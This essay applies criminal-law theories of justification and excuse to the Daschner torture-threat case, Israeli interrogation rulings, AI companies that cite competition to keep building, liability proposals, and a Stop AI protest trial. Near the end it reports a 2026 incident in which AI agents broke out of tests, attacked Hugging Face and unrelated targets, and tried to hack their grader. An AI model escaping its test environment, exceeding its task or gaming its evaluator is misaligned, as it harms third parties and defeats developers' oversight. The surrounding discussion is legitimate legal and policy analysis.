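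Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, feared that Jakob would soon die of hunger and cold. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), he first ordered officers to use force on Gäfgen that evening. His heads of department objected and proposed questioning Gäfgen further and having him meet the boy's family. Early the next morning Daschner bypassed them and gave the order to a detective, Ortwin Ennigkeit, who told Gäfgen that a specially trained man would cause him considerable pain. Daschner intended to carry out the threat. Another officer was to come by helicopter and inflict the pain without leaving injuries, and a police doctor had agreed to supervise. After about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where the body was. The same day, Daschner recorded in the police file what he had ordered and why.

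Gäfgen was sentenced to life in prison. In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting a subordinate to commit it. The judges held that the threat could not be justified as a lesser evil because it violated human dignity, which the German constitution protects absolutely. Braum reports in *Erosionen der Menschenwürde* that they also rejected defence of others, partly because milder methods remained, and that they did not excuse either man on grounds of necessity or mistake.

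Yet the judges only cautioned the two men. They set fines of €3,600 for Ennigkeit and €10,800 for Daschner, payable only if the men reoffended during a probation period. The World Socialist Web Site (2005) reported that the prosecutor had sought a €27,000 fine with two years' probation for Daschner, and that the usual minimum for such an offence was six months in prison.

### Four messages about the threat

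A court could have told the public that Daschner acted rightly, that he acted wrongly but was not to blame, that he was guilty but deserved leniency, or that he was guilty and deserved punishment. Each of these views has had supporters.

Volker Erb, a professor of criminal law at Mainz, defended the first view shortly before the verdict. In *Stellungnahme zum „Fall Daschner“* (2004), he complained that people had reacted to the word "torture" and neglected the right to defend someone against murder. He thought the threat would have been lawful if the boy had been alive and nothing milder would have saved him. German law requires defenders to use the mildest means that will work, but they need not show that they do less harm than they prevent. Other supporters of this view add that the child can only wait, while a kidnapper can end the threat at any moment by talking.

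They also point out that the police may shoot a hostage-taker dead, which is surely worse for him than a threat. Braum replies that a marksman only does something to the gunman, whereas torture forces a person to cooperate. But most kidnappers would still rather be threatened than shot. His better reply is that a marksman can see whom he has to stop, while an interrogator is seeking information he doesn't yet have. Daschner's officers had good evidence that Gäfgen was involved, but they didn't know whether he had accomplices.

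In *May a State Torture Suspects to Save the Life of Innocents?*, Ambos argues that if a court called the threat lawful, Gäfgen would have no right to defend himself against it. That is unlikely to trouble Erb, since a man hiding a dying child has little claim to fight off the people looking for him. Ambos is more convincing about the effect on other police forces, which would learn that they may do the same, even though their next suspect might know nothing.

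Even if Erb is right about the law, the threat could not have saved Jakob, who had been dead for four days. On the classification that Fletcher, Robinson and Gardner share, Daschner, like the woman who shot the meter-reader, acted on a mistake and could claim at most an excuse. According to Ambos, most German scholars would acquit him for a different reason, holding that someone who makes this kind of mistake lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires.

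Ambos prefers the second message. He thinks that torture is always wrongful, but that we can't always expect an officer to resist the pressure to use it when nothing else will save a life. Excusing the officer would keep the prohibition intact and still be fair to him.

This fits an exhausted detective better than it fits Daschner. The Frankfurt judges accepted that both men were worn out and under extreme pressure, but noted that Daschner had not acted on impulse, since he had given the same order the evening before. His heads of department also believed that a child might be dying, yet they refused, as Brooks had in the lifeboat. If Gardner is right that we should ask what to expect of someone in a particular role, we should expect a deputy police chief to listen to them. The ordinary German excuse would not have helped either man, because it does not cover saving strangers.

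The court chose the third message. It treated the officers' sole concern to save the boy, their clean records, the damage to their careers and Daschner's frank note as mitigating factors, but held against the officers that they had risked spoiling the case against a murderer. The judges thought the convictions alone made clear that officials may not order force to obtain information. Ambos calls the outcome Solomonic because it upheld the prohibition while showing some understanding for the men who broke it.

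The European Court of Human Rights came closer to the fourth message. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment* explains that the Grand Chamber ruled on Gäfgen's complaint in June 2010, finding that the threat was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to count as torture. Ast emphasises in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* that the judges allowed no exception even when someone's life is at risk.

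Germany argued that Gäfgen was no longer a victim because its own courts had remedied the violation. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that they had plainly acknowledged it, but found that they had not provided sufficient redress. It accepted that Daschner's conduct differed from brutality that officials commit arbitrarily and then try to hide. Even so, it found the fines almost token and thought that, because they were also suspended, the punishment was far too lenient for the wrong and too weak to deter other officers. It also criticised Daschner's later appointment as head of the police authority for technology, logistics and administration.

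Six of the seventeen judges who heard the case at the European Court of Human Rights dissented on this point. They wrote that the majority had merely confirmed what German judges had said "expressly and unequivocally" years earlier, and asked what useful purpose the ruling served.

Gardner's *Why Blame?* distinguishes blame from reproach. On his account, blame is an attitude that is appropriate if the person deserves it, whatever good or harm it does. A reproach expresses that blame to the person, and we can judge it by what it achieves. The judges in Frankfurt and Strasbourg roughly agreed on how much Daschner was to blame. They disagreed mainly about whether a reproach without a penalty would do enough to deter other officers.

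The Strasbourg majority had a strong point about the appointment, since police officers will take a conviction less seriously if the convicted official goes on to run a police authority. It is less clear that a fine that had to be paid would have deterred anyone. A police chief who believes that a child is dying will hardly be stopped by a €10,800 fine. But he needs other people to carry out his order, and a heavier sentence would give a detective or a doctor a good reason to refuse.

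| Message | Who supports it | What the court would do |
|---|---|---|
| The act was right | Erb, if the boy had been alive | Acquit |
| The act was wrong, but the person is not to blame | Ambos, for some officers | Acquit |
| The person is guilty but deserves leniency | The Frankfurt judges | Convict, with little or no penalty |
| The person is guilty and deserves punishment | The Strasbourg majority | Convict, with a real penalty |

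### Telling two acquittals apart

Suppose the Frankfurt judges had acquitted Daschner without giving reasons. Police officers could have concluded either that they may threaten kidnappers or only that the court had been lenient with a tired man. *Justification versus Excuse* illustrates this danger with the example of the battered woman. The danger is greater when the defendant is an official, because his colleagues will look to the verdict for guidance about their own work.

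Robinson has proposed replacing the general verdict of "not guilty" with verdicts that include the reason for acquittal. A jury would declare either that the defendant's conduct was justified, and so lawful in the circumstances, or that he had broken the law but was blameless because he had an excuse. The proposal follows from Robinson's wider view that criminal law has two functions, setting rules for conduct and determining who should be punished, and that a bare acquittal confuses them.

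The proposal has the same problem that the firefighter's case raised for Robinson's theory. Judges who agreed with Erb would want to tell the police that they may threaten a kidnapper to save a living child. But because Jakob was already dead, the judges would have to return a verdict of blameless violation. They would then have to add an explanation to avoid misleading officers, who would learn more from the explanation than from the verdict.

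German judges already have to give written reasons, so Braum could praise the Frankfurt court for its care. English and American juries give no reasons, so Robinson's verdicts would add more there. Chin's worries about extra hearings and appeals would also be more serious there.

Written reasons still reach few people. The headline of DW's *Police Chief Fined in Torture Case* (2004) omitted that the fine was suspended, though the article reported it. Braum also suspected that most of the public approved of the threat as a necessary exception, whatever the judges wrote. More precise acquittals would not distinguish leniency from deserved punishment, because both follow a conviction. Only the sentence and the reasons for it can do that. A suspended fine might mean that Daschner was barely to blame, or that the judges thought the conviction was punishment enough.

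### Calling an official to answer

The philosopher R. A. Duff focuses more on the trial than on the wording of the verdict. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), he describes a criminal trial as a way for citizens to call one another to answer for public wrongs. Once the prosecution proves that the defendant committed the offence, he must answer for it, which he can do by offering a justification or an excuse. The court condemns him only if his answer is inadequate. For Duff, being responsible for something means having to answer for it, which leaves open whether one deserves blame or punishment.

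On this account, prosecutors would have been wrong to drop the case out of sympathy, even if they had expected an acquittal. Daschner had used public power over a man in custody in a way the law forbids, so the public was entitled to hear and judge his reasons. He had already begun to give them in his note to the file. Gäfgen testified at the trial, and his presence there made it clear that the police must account even for how they treat a child's murderer.

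Duff's account also shows that a bare acquittal leaves out why the defendant was acquitted. The verdict is "not guilty" whether he had an alibi and so had nothing to answer for, injured or killed someone in self-defence and gave a good answer for it, or could answer only that nobody could have expected better of him.

It is harder to say whether Duff should side with the Frankfurt court or the Strasbourg court. The Frankfurt court had already condemned Daschner by convicting him, and he had answered for himself more openly than most officials do. But Duff also thinks that punishment should communicate how serious the wrong was, and by that standard a suspended fine seems too light for planning to torture a prisoner.

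Putting one official on trial works best when that official alone made the decision. It works less well when an agency approved the conduct in advance and the interrogator can say that he followed the rules.

### Planning on a defence

Israel's General Security Service had rules of this kind. In 1987, a government commission chaired by a retired judge, Moshe Landau, concluded that interrogators could use "a moderate degree of physical pressure" to save lives, and could plead necessity if they were prosecuted. The government approved the commission's recommendations, and directives set out when interrogators could use particular methods and who had to authorise them. Interrogators tied suspects for hours to low, tilted chairs, with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. They also shook suspects violently, and one died after being shaken.

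Human rights groups and several suspects challenged these methods before the Supreme Court of Israel in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). The state relied on the ticking bomb case, in which a suspect knows where a bomb is and will not say. It argued that hurting the suspect would be the lesser evil and something society should encourage, so superiors could tell interrogators in advance when to do it.

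Aharon Barak, the court's president, was prepared to assume that an interrogator could plead necessity at his trial, even if the bomb had not been due to explode for weeks. Ambos objects that with weeks to spare the police could probably find the bomb another way. But Barak denied that a possible defence gives an agency any authority. He described necessity as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", whereas directives set general rules for situations that an agency expects to meet again. If the state wanted interrogators to use force, parliament would have to pass a law that respected Israel's constitutional protection of dignity and liberty. The court therefore declared that the agency had no authority to use the methods.

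Fletcher argues in *Excuse* that nobody can plan on being excused, and his argument applies to agencies too. An interrogator who checks a directive, asks a senior officer for permission and waits for the answer is still in control of himself, which counts against an excuse. Daschner's arrangements for the doctor and the helicopter count against an excuse for the same reason.

Relying on an excuse is different from foreseeing that one may need it. Milhizer's mother may know that she would rob a store if a kidnapper took her son, and she would still be excused. She would lose the excuse if she went ahead because she was counting on an acquittal. But an organisation that foresees pressure can usually do something about it. A security service can train interrogators in lawful methods and recruit more informants. If it does neither, it is partly responsible for the emergency it later pleads, which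 on Fletcher's account defeats the excuse. AI firms that foresee competitive pressure face the same objection.

The Frankfurt judges were lenient with the officers partly because no German criminal court had dealt with such a conflict before. That is no longer true, so a police chief who threatens torture in future would be unwise to expect a suspended fine like Daschner's.

Fletcher's argument does not apply to justifications in the same way, because planning an act is not evidence that the act is wrong. Fire services train people to burn firebreaks, and having practised does not make a firefighter's act less justified. This gives some support to the Israeli state's position. If hurting a suspect is right in some situation, it seems odd to let an interrogator do it but forbid his superiors to prepare him.

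Barak's answer rests on the limits of state power. An official needs a statute before he may infringe someone's rights, and the possibility that a court might acquit him does not give him that authority. This leaves private citizens free to plan on a justification, at least where they need no special power to act. The argument does not depend on treating necessity as an excuse, and Barak did not classify it as one. In the Israeli code, "justification" is the name of a separate defence for people whom the law obliges or authorises to act.

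Interrogators' mistakes are another reason why a justification for one act may not extend to a practice. Suppose interrogators who believe they are facing a ticking bomb are right one time in ten. Judged by the facts, hurting the suspect might be justified in that one case, but a directive has to cover all ten, because nobody can tell them apart beforehand. Whoever writes it must also consider how interrogators will stretch it to cover other cases. Some of the petitioners complained that the agency was using its methods when there was no ticking bomb.

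Officials who planned ahead also had time to ask permission, as the conjoined twins' surgeons did. The Israeli government had twelve years between the commission's report and the ruling to ask parliament for a law, but the judges found that no statute gave interrogators these powers.

Braum thinks a law permitting torture in exceptional cases would make matters worse. The state would have to define the exceptions, appoint judges to approve each use, and train doctors and police officers to carry it out. He calls this imagined system a federal torture code. Barak left the question of physical force to parliament, although he described the prohibition of torture as absolute. The Frankfurt judges' reading of the German constitution leaves parliament no such choice, because they held that no interest can outweigh human dignity.

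One of the Israeli judges, Yaakov Kedmi, agreed that the methods were illegal but could not accept that the state should be helpless while a bomb was ticking. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which the Attorney General could authorise exceptional methods in such emergencies. His colleagues did not adopt the proposal, but Barak did allow the Attorney General to issue guidelines on when interrogators who plead necessity will not stand trial. An interrogator who knows those guidelines can rely on them almost as he could have relied on a directive. Ambos assumes that states will prosecute torture, but notes that Israeli practice has differed since 1999. Without a prosecution, the interrogator never has to answer publicly for what he did, and no court decides whether he had a defence.

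## AI firms that say competition leaves them no choice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. His company builds AI itself, including the Claude models, and in the prospectus for its share sale it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A company that believes this needs a good reason to keep building AI, and Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, that some rivals building it are less careful, and that a company that stopped alone would lose the money and influence it uses to make AI safer.

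Anthropic makes this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment because of what Anthropic called a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the company that had paused could no longer do useful work on safety. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". It kept the argument in the version that took effect in July. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that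 a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

OpenAI similarly said in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly if it did.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks his company, Anthropic, can make AI less dangerous overall than it would be if the company didn't exist. He added that "we would stop" if he ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely.

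Amodei claims that going on is the right choice, so his plea is mainly one of lesser evils. Someone with a gun to his head, by contrast, can't promise to stop if he changes his mind. If Amodei is wrong about the facts, he could still argue that his mistake was reasonable. A firm that says competition leaves it "no choice" is making a different plea, that it is under pressure and nobody could fairly expect it to give up its business while its rivals carry on.

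### What a six-week delay shows

The November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No accident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic had earlier held back another model, Mythos, for four months.

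So the company did have a choice, and it could probably have afforded a more expensive one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. Outside investors also can't easily compel it to act differently. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people it affects. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

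The delay did much less for public safety than its length suggests. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which implies that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Another measure could matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied throughout the coming acceleration.

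Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay that milestone by about two months. Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommends for everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

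These figures weaken the plea of pressure. A firm that can wait 14 days can probably wait 30, so having no choice doesn't explain why it settled on 14. The figures do less damage to the plea of lesser evils. If six weeks of one company's restraint gains the world three days, a year at the same rate would gain less than four weeks, and the company might by then have lost its lead. That is a respectable reason for not stopping alone, but it depends on what rivals would do in the meantime.

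The delay may also have set Anthropic back very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and was going to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. If so, the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic could slow down without falling behind its competitors.

### The plea applied to an invented firm

In an invented example, rival AI firms' systems would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a company called Marlow did not exist. Marlow's own systems add 2 percentage points of risk, but Marlow removes 3 by drawing customers and staff away from less careful rivals, so the total falls to 9 per cent.

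Building such systems is legal, so under Fletcher's scheme Marlow has violated no norm and needs no defence. But suppose it were a crime to expose the public to a serious risk of catastrophe. If Marlow went ahead to lower the total risk, Robinson and Gardner could both call that justified, at least if the total is what matters. Fletcher probably would not, because he requires an imminent danger, and an AI company has had years to put its case to Congress.

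The Model Penal Code's lesser-evils defence doesn't mention imminence, but it has two other limits that could prevent Marlow from using it. It is unavailable where the legislature has plainly chosen to exclude it. Someone who recklessly or negligently helped to create the emergency also can't use it against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. Amodei admits that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", so a prosecutor could argue that the leader helped to create the race it now relies on as a defence.

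Now suppose that Marlow removes only 1 point, because its main rival has secretly adopted much better safeguards. The total is 11 per cent, and the world would be safer without Marlow, but all the evidence Marlow can get still indicates that it removes 3. Robinson and Gardner would excuse Marlow for a reasonable mistake, as they would the woman who shot the meter-reader. Fletcher would agree only if the danger Marlow believed in was imminent, because otherwise Marlow would have been unjustified even if its beliefs had been true. Greenawalt might call Marlow justified, as he did the firefighter.

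In a real case the argument would be about whether the mistake was reasonable. A company can test its own models, but it has to guess how dangerous its rivals' models are, and it profits from guessing that they are dangerous. Gardner would hold the company to an expert's standard. To its credit, Anthropic has agreed to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, but they can check only the risk the company adds, not the risk it removes.

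Finally, suppose that Marlow removes 3 points and knows it, but cares only about profit. Robinson's verdict stays the same, and Fletcher's usually does too, since Marlow knows the justifying facts. Gardner would deny the defence, because profit is not a reason that the lesser-evils defence readmits. Edwards would also deny it, because Marlow would have gone ahead even if the total had risen, and would have had no excuse for doing so.

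| Marlow's situation | Fletcher | Robinson | Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 3 points and acts to lower the risk | Justified only if the danger is imminent | Justified | Justified |
| Removes 1 point but reasonably believes it removes 3 | Excused only if the danger it believed in was imminent | Excused | Excused |
| Removes 3 points, knows it, and acts only for profit | Usually the same as in the first row | Justified | Not justified |
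| Removes 1 point, knows it, and acts only for profit | No defence | No defence | No defence |

Most companies have mixed motives, so a useful test is whether the firm would stop if it learned that it was increasing the total risk. Amodei's promise doesn't quite meet this test. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to think that AI could not be built safely, but he could keep believing that it can be while his company raises the risk.

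### How many firms can be the safer one

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and said its approach would be safer. Each new company presented itself as the more responsible alternative, and each added to the competition without driving out an existing competitor.

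Most of these firms can be safer than average, though not all of them can. Suppose four firms share the market equally, and the risk would be 2, 2, 2 or 10 per cent if one of them had the whole market. The average is 4 per cent. If one of the three safer firms dropped out and the others divided its share equally, the average would rise to about 4.7 per cent, so each of the three can truthfully say that the world is better off with it. Only the most dangerous firm would be wrong to say so. But this assumes that the firms divide a fixed amount of business. If each firm also makes the others hurry, and so adds one percentage point to the total risk, the risk with all four is 8 per cent. Without one of the safer firms it would be about 7.7 per cent, so none of the four can truthfully say that the world is better off with it.

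Anthropic's best reply is that it makes its rivals safer. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. If influence works like this, all four firms could be right, since each could be improving the others. But a leading firm also gives its rivals a reason to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and notes that Amodei admits a company can also set an example from second place.

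Even if each firm is right that AI would be built without it, the firms together can't say that AI is coming anyway, because they are the ones building it. Each man in Erdemović's squad could likewise say that the other seven would have done the shooting. The AI firms have had a much better chance than those soldiers to refuse together. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours.

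Amodei answers that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. The obstacle is real, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and the firms deserve credit for asking for rules that would bind them. But the surgeons who separated the conjoined twins waited for the court's answer before they operated, while the firms have kept developing AI without waiting for the government's.

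### People who never agreed

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, puts the plea in numbers. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when a careful company develops it quickly, and only 60 per cent when someone else does, then a careful company that stops alone makes a good outcome less likely. The arithmetic is right, but the risk falls on billions of people, and nobody has asked them whether they accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

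The firms have a better argument here than Dudley had in the lifeboat. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, Marlow lowers each person's chance of dying in it from 10 per cent to 9 and sacrifices no one for the rest. The philosopher Johann Frick argued in 2015 that we should judge a risky policy by what it does to each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. On this view, Marlow could defend itself to each person separately, without adding up lives.

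The argument fails if the risks fall on different people. Suppose the 3 points of risk that Marlow removes threatened mainly people in Asia, while the 2 points it adds threaten mainly Europeans. The total still falls, but a European could object that Marlow has made her less safe for the sake of strangers. Even improving everyone's prospects may not justify acting without their consent, just as a surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient without asking her, even if the operation would do her good.

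Nobody can get individual consent from eight billion people, and a rule that required it from everyone put at risk would also forbid cars and power stations. The usual substitute is a public decision, in which a legislature weighs the danger, sets conditions and can reverse its decision later. Drivers endanger one another, but almost nobody imposes a risk on an AI firm like the one it imposes on them, so the need for a public decision is greater. Amodei accepts that "society must have a say", and he thinks slowing down would give it more time to have one.

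He also insists that people die because of delay. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This is a serious point, because deaths from disease count in any comparison of evils. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it was ready, which is a very generous assumption, each month of delay would mean 2.5 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk, spread over eight billion people, amounts to 80 million expected deaths, as many as 32 months of delay. On these assumptions, it would be worth waiting more than two years to remove one point of risk, even without counting future generations.

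### Whether a company can have an excuse

If the comparison goes against the firms, they might argue instead that competitive pressure excuses them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI comes to improve itself. Losing customers to a competitor, however much money is at stake, would not qualify under section 35 of the German code, which excuses only people who act to avert a danger to life, limb or freedom. Nor would it meet the Model Penal Code's duress defence, which requires a threat of unlawful force.

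Philosophers also disagree about whether the excuse could belong to the company itself or only to the people in it. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that companies aren't morally responsible for anything, because only human beings form intentions and carry them out. If so, a company needs no excuse and can't have one. Peter French had argued in 1979 that companies can be morally responsible, because their internal decision-making rules turn what their staff do into acts with the company's own reasons, which may not be those of any one employee.

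Philip Pettit supported French's conclusion in 2007 with a puzzle about voting. Adapted to this case, it concerns a board of three that will pause only if the danger is serious, a pause would reduce it, and the company can afford one. The first director doubts that the danger is serious, the second doubts that a pause would help, and the third doubts that the company can afford it. A majority accepts each reason for pausing, yet all three directors vote against it, so the company goes ahead against reasons that its own board accepts. Each director may have made a reasonable mistake, and if so, nobody is at fault unless the company can be. Pettit concludes that we should hold the company responsible as well, so that people can't escape responsibility by the way they organise themselves.

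Pettit seems right about this, and his view leaves companies some excuses. A company gathers evidence and forms beliefs through its procedures, so it can make a reasonable mistake. It can't be terrified, and it responds to pressure by deliberating, so Fletcher's account of duress hardly fits it. It could come closest to duress through its staff, for example if a gunman forced an engineer to release a dangerous model. Gardner's account, on which an excuse depends on what we may expect of someone in a role, is easier to apply. A drug company that skipped its safety trials because a rival had skipped them would have no excuse, however close it was to bankruptcy. It is hard to see why we should expect less of an AI company that thinks its product might kill everyone.

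The firms also chose to enter the race, which on Fletcher's account weakens any plea based on the pressure of being in it. A company that sets out in a policy what it will do if its rivals go ahead has made a plan, and that counts against an excuse, as Daschner's arrangements for the doctor did.

Employees, unlike companies, feel fear, but the threat they face is usually the loss of a good job, which at most mitigates their blame. They are also free to resign. Trent reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so days before Amodei's September essay, saying that people building these systems sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with him and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years, but was still in his post. Someone who stays to do alignment work may say that a less careful person would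 otherwise do it. Companies make the same plea, and it is more convincing from an employee who works on reducing the danger than from one who works on making the models more powerful.

### If the firms have only an excuse

An excuse wouldn't give the firms a right to carry on. A government may stop conduct that is wrong but blameless, as the police may stop a sincere but mistaken man who is about to shoot a meter-reader. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI before it, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It is harder to settle whether private citizens may obstruct a firm, because they don't have the government's authority.

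A justification wouldn't protect the firms from regulation for long, however. Marlow lowers the risk only because its rivals go on building. A law that stopped all of them would remove Marlow's justification, just as a guard who offered Lovercamp a safe cell would remove her reason to run. Marlow would have a fair complaint only about a law that stopped Marlow alone, since that would raise the risk from 9 per cent back to 10.

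A law that binds only American firms lies between the two, which is why China matters so much to this argument. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. But if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. So even a critic who wants a pause accepts competition as a reason to continue, if someone has first made a serious attempt to end that competition.

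If the firms have an excuse, people can fairly condemn the practice without calling anyone wicked. In public debate, people often don't separate criticism of the practice from criticism of those responsible. Trent, for instance, treats existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. Lifland commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts but thinks Amodei's policy falls far short of what is needed. Lifland's tone is right if the firms have made a reasonable mistake. If they are justified, even that criticism goes too far, and if they know they are raising the risk for money, it is too mild.

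What the firms owe depends on the theory of compensation. Suppose one of Marlow's models escapes its controls and does $50 million of damage to a chain of hospitals. Amodei, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying regulations should not protect them from being sued. Under that rule the hospitals would get nothing if Marlow had been careful. They would be paid even then if the duty to compensate comes from infringing their rights, or from exposing them to a risk that they did not impose on Marlow in return. Fletcher let some excuses cancel such a duty, but Marlow's mistake would not cancel it here, because the mistake was about its rivals and not about the danger of its own model.

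### Paying for near misses

No rule of compensation can apply after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company that caused it, and Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover such a catastrophe. If a firm knows it will never pay for the worst outcomes, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent them.

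In 2024 the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. When a system did limited harm in a way that showed it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk, because no one could pay for the catastrophe after it happened.

Suppose a court values each of eight billion lives at $10 million. Extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would cost $80 billion. If that risk were expected to produce four near misses that reached court, each would carry $20 billion in extra damages. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover a risk of extinction of less than two in a million. Marlow's 2 percentage points of risk would cost $1.6 quadrillion, which no company could pay, so Weil's rule would amount to a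 ban for a firm as dangerous as Marlow.

Such a rule would have to deal with incidents like one in 2026, when a swarm of AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, so an ordinary lawsuit would cost OpenAI very little. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet, but that danger comes from future agents. Weil would charge a company for the risk it ran with the system it actually used. If these agents could hardly have caused a catastrophe, the extra damages should be small.

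American courts would also have trouble awarding the large sums. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $20 billion on top of $1 million of damage is twenty thousand times the compensation. Punitive damages also normally condemn a defendant for malice or recklessness, which would be unfair to a firm with a good excuse. Weil would award them without proof of either, so they would work more like a price than a punishment. Congress might do better to call them a price and collect the money itself.

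The draft SAFE AI Act, another of the bills that Hashim and colleagues discuss, is less ambitious. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face well. It would give the hospitals a claim that Amodei's rule would deny them if the final text requires no proof of carelessness, but would otherwise add little to existing law. Either way, the clause may not apply when a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, because the model does what he intended, and when a dangerous failure hurts nobody, there is no third party to sue. The separate CLAIM Act, described in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026), would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, but it too depends on someone having a claim to bring. The power to block a model matters more for the worst risks, because a regulator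 can use it before anyone is hurt.

The firms can object that all these rules make Marlow pay for the 2 points of risk it adds without crediting it for the 3 it removes. If the cost drove Marlow out of business, the risk would go back up. This is a strong objection to a rule that applies only to Marlow. But if its rivals had to pay on the same terms for the 7 points they still add, they would pay three and a half times as much as Marlow. The market would then favor careful firms, which Amodei says he wants. The objection still holds when the rivals are abroad and no American court can reach them.

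## The protester who blocked OpenAI's doors

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of a small group called Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Guido Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, then sat down in front of them with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at the City College of San Francisco for more than forty years. The group wants a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI, which it thinks will probably lead to human extinction. According to the local broadcaster KQED, which had a reporter there, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives.

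OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS* (2026), officers told the protesters they were on private property but could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

The defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial because they hoped a jury would hear about the danger of extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn, the first member of the group to stand trial in the city, planned to plead necessity, and her lawyers still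 hoped to call Altman if the judge allowed that defence.

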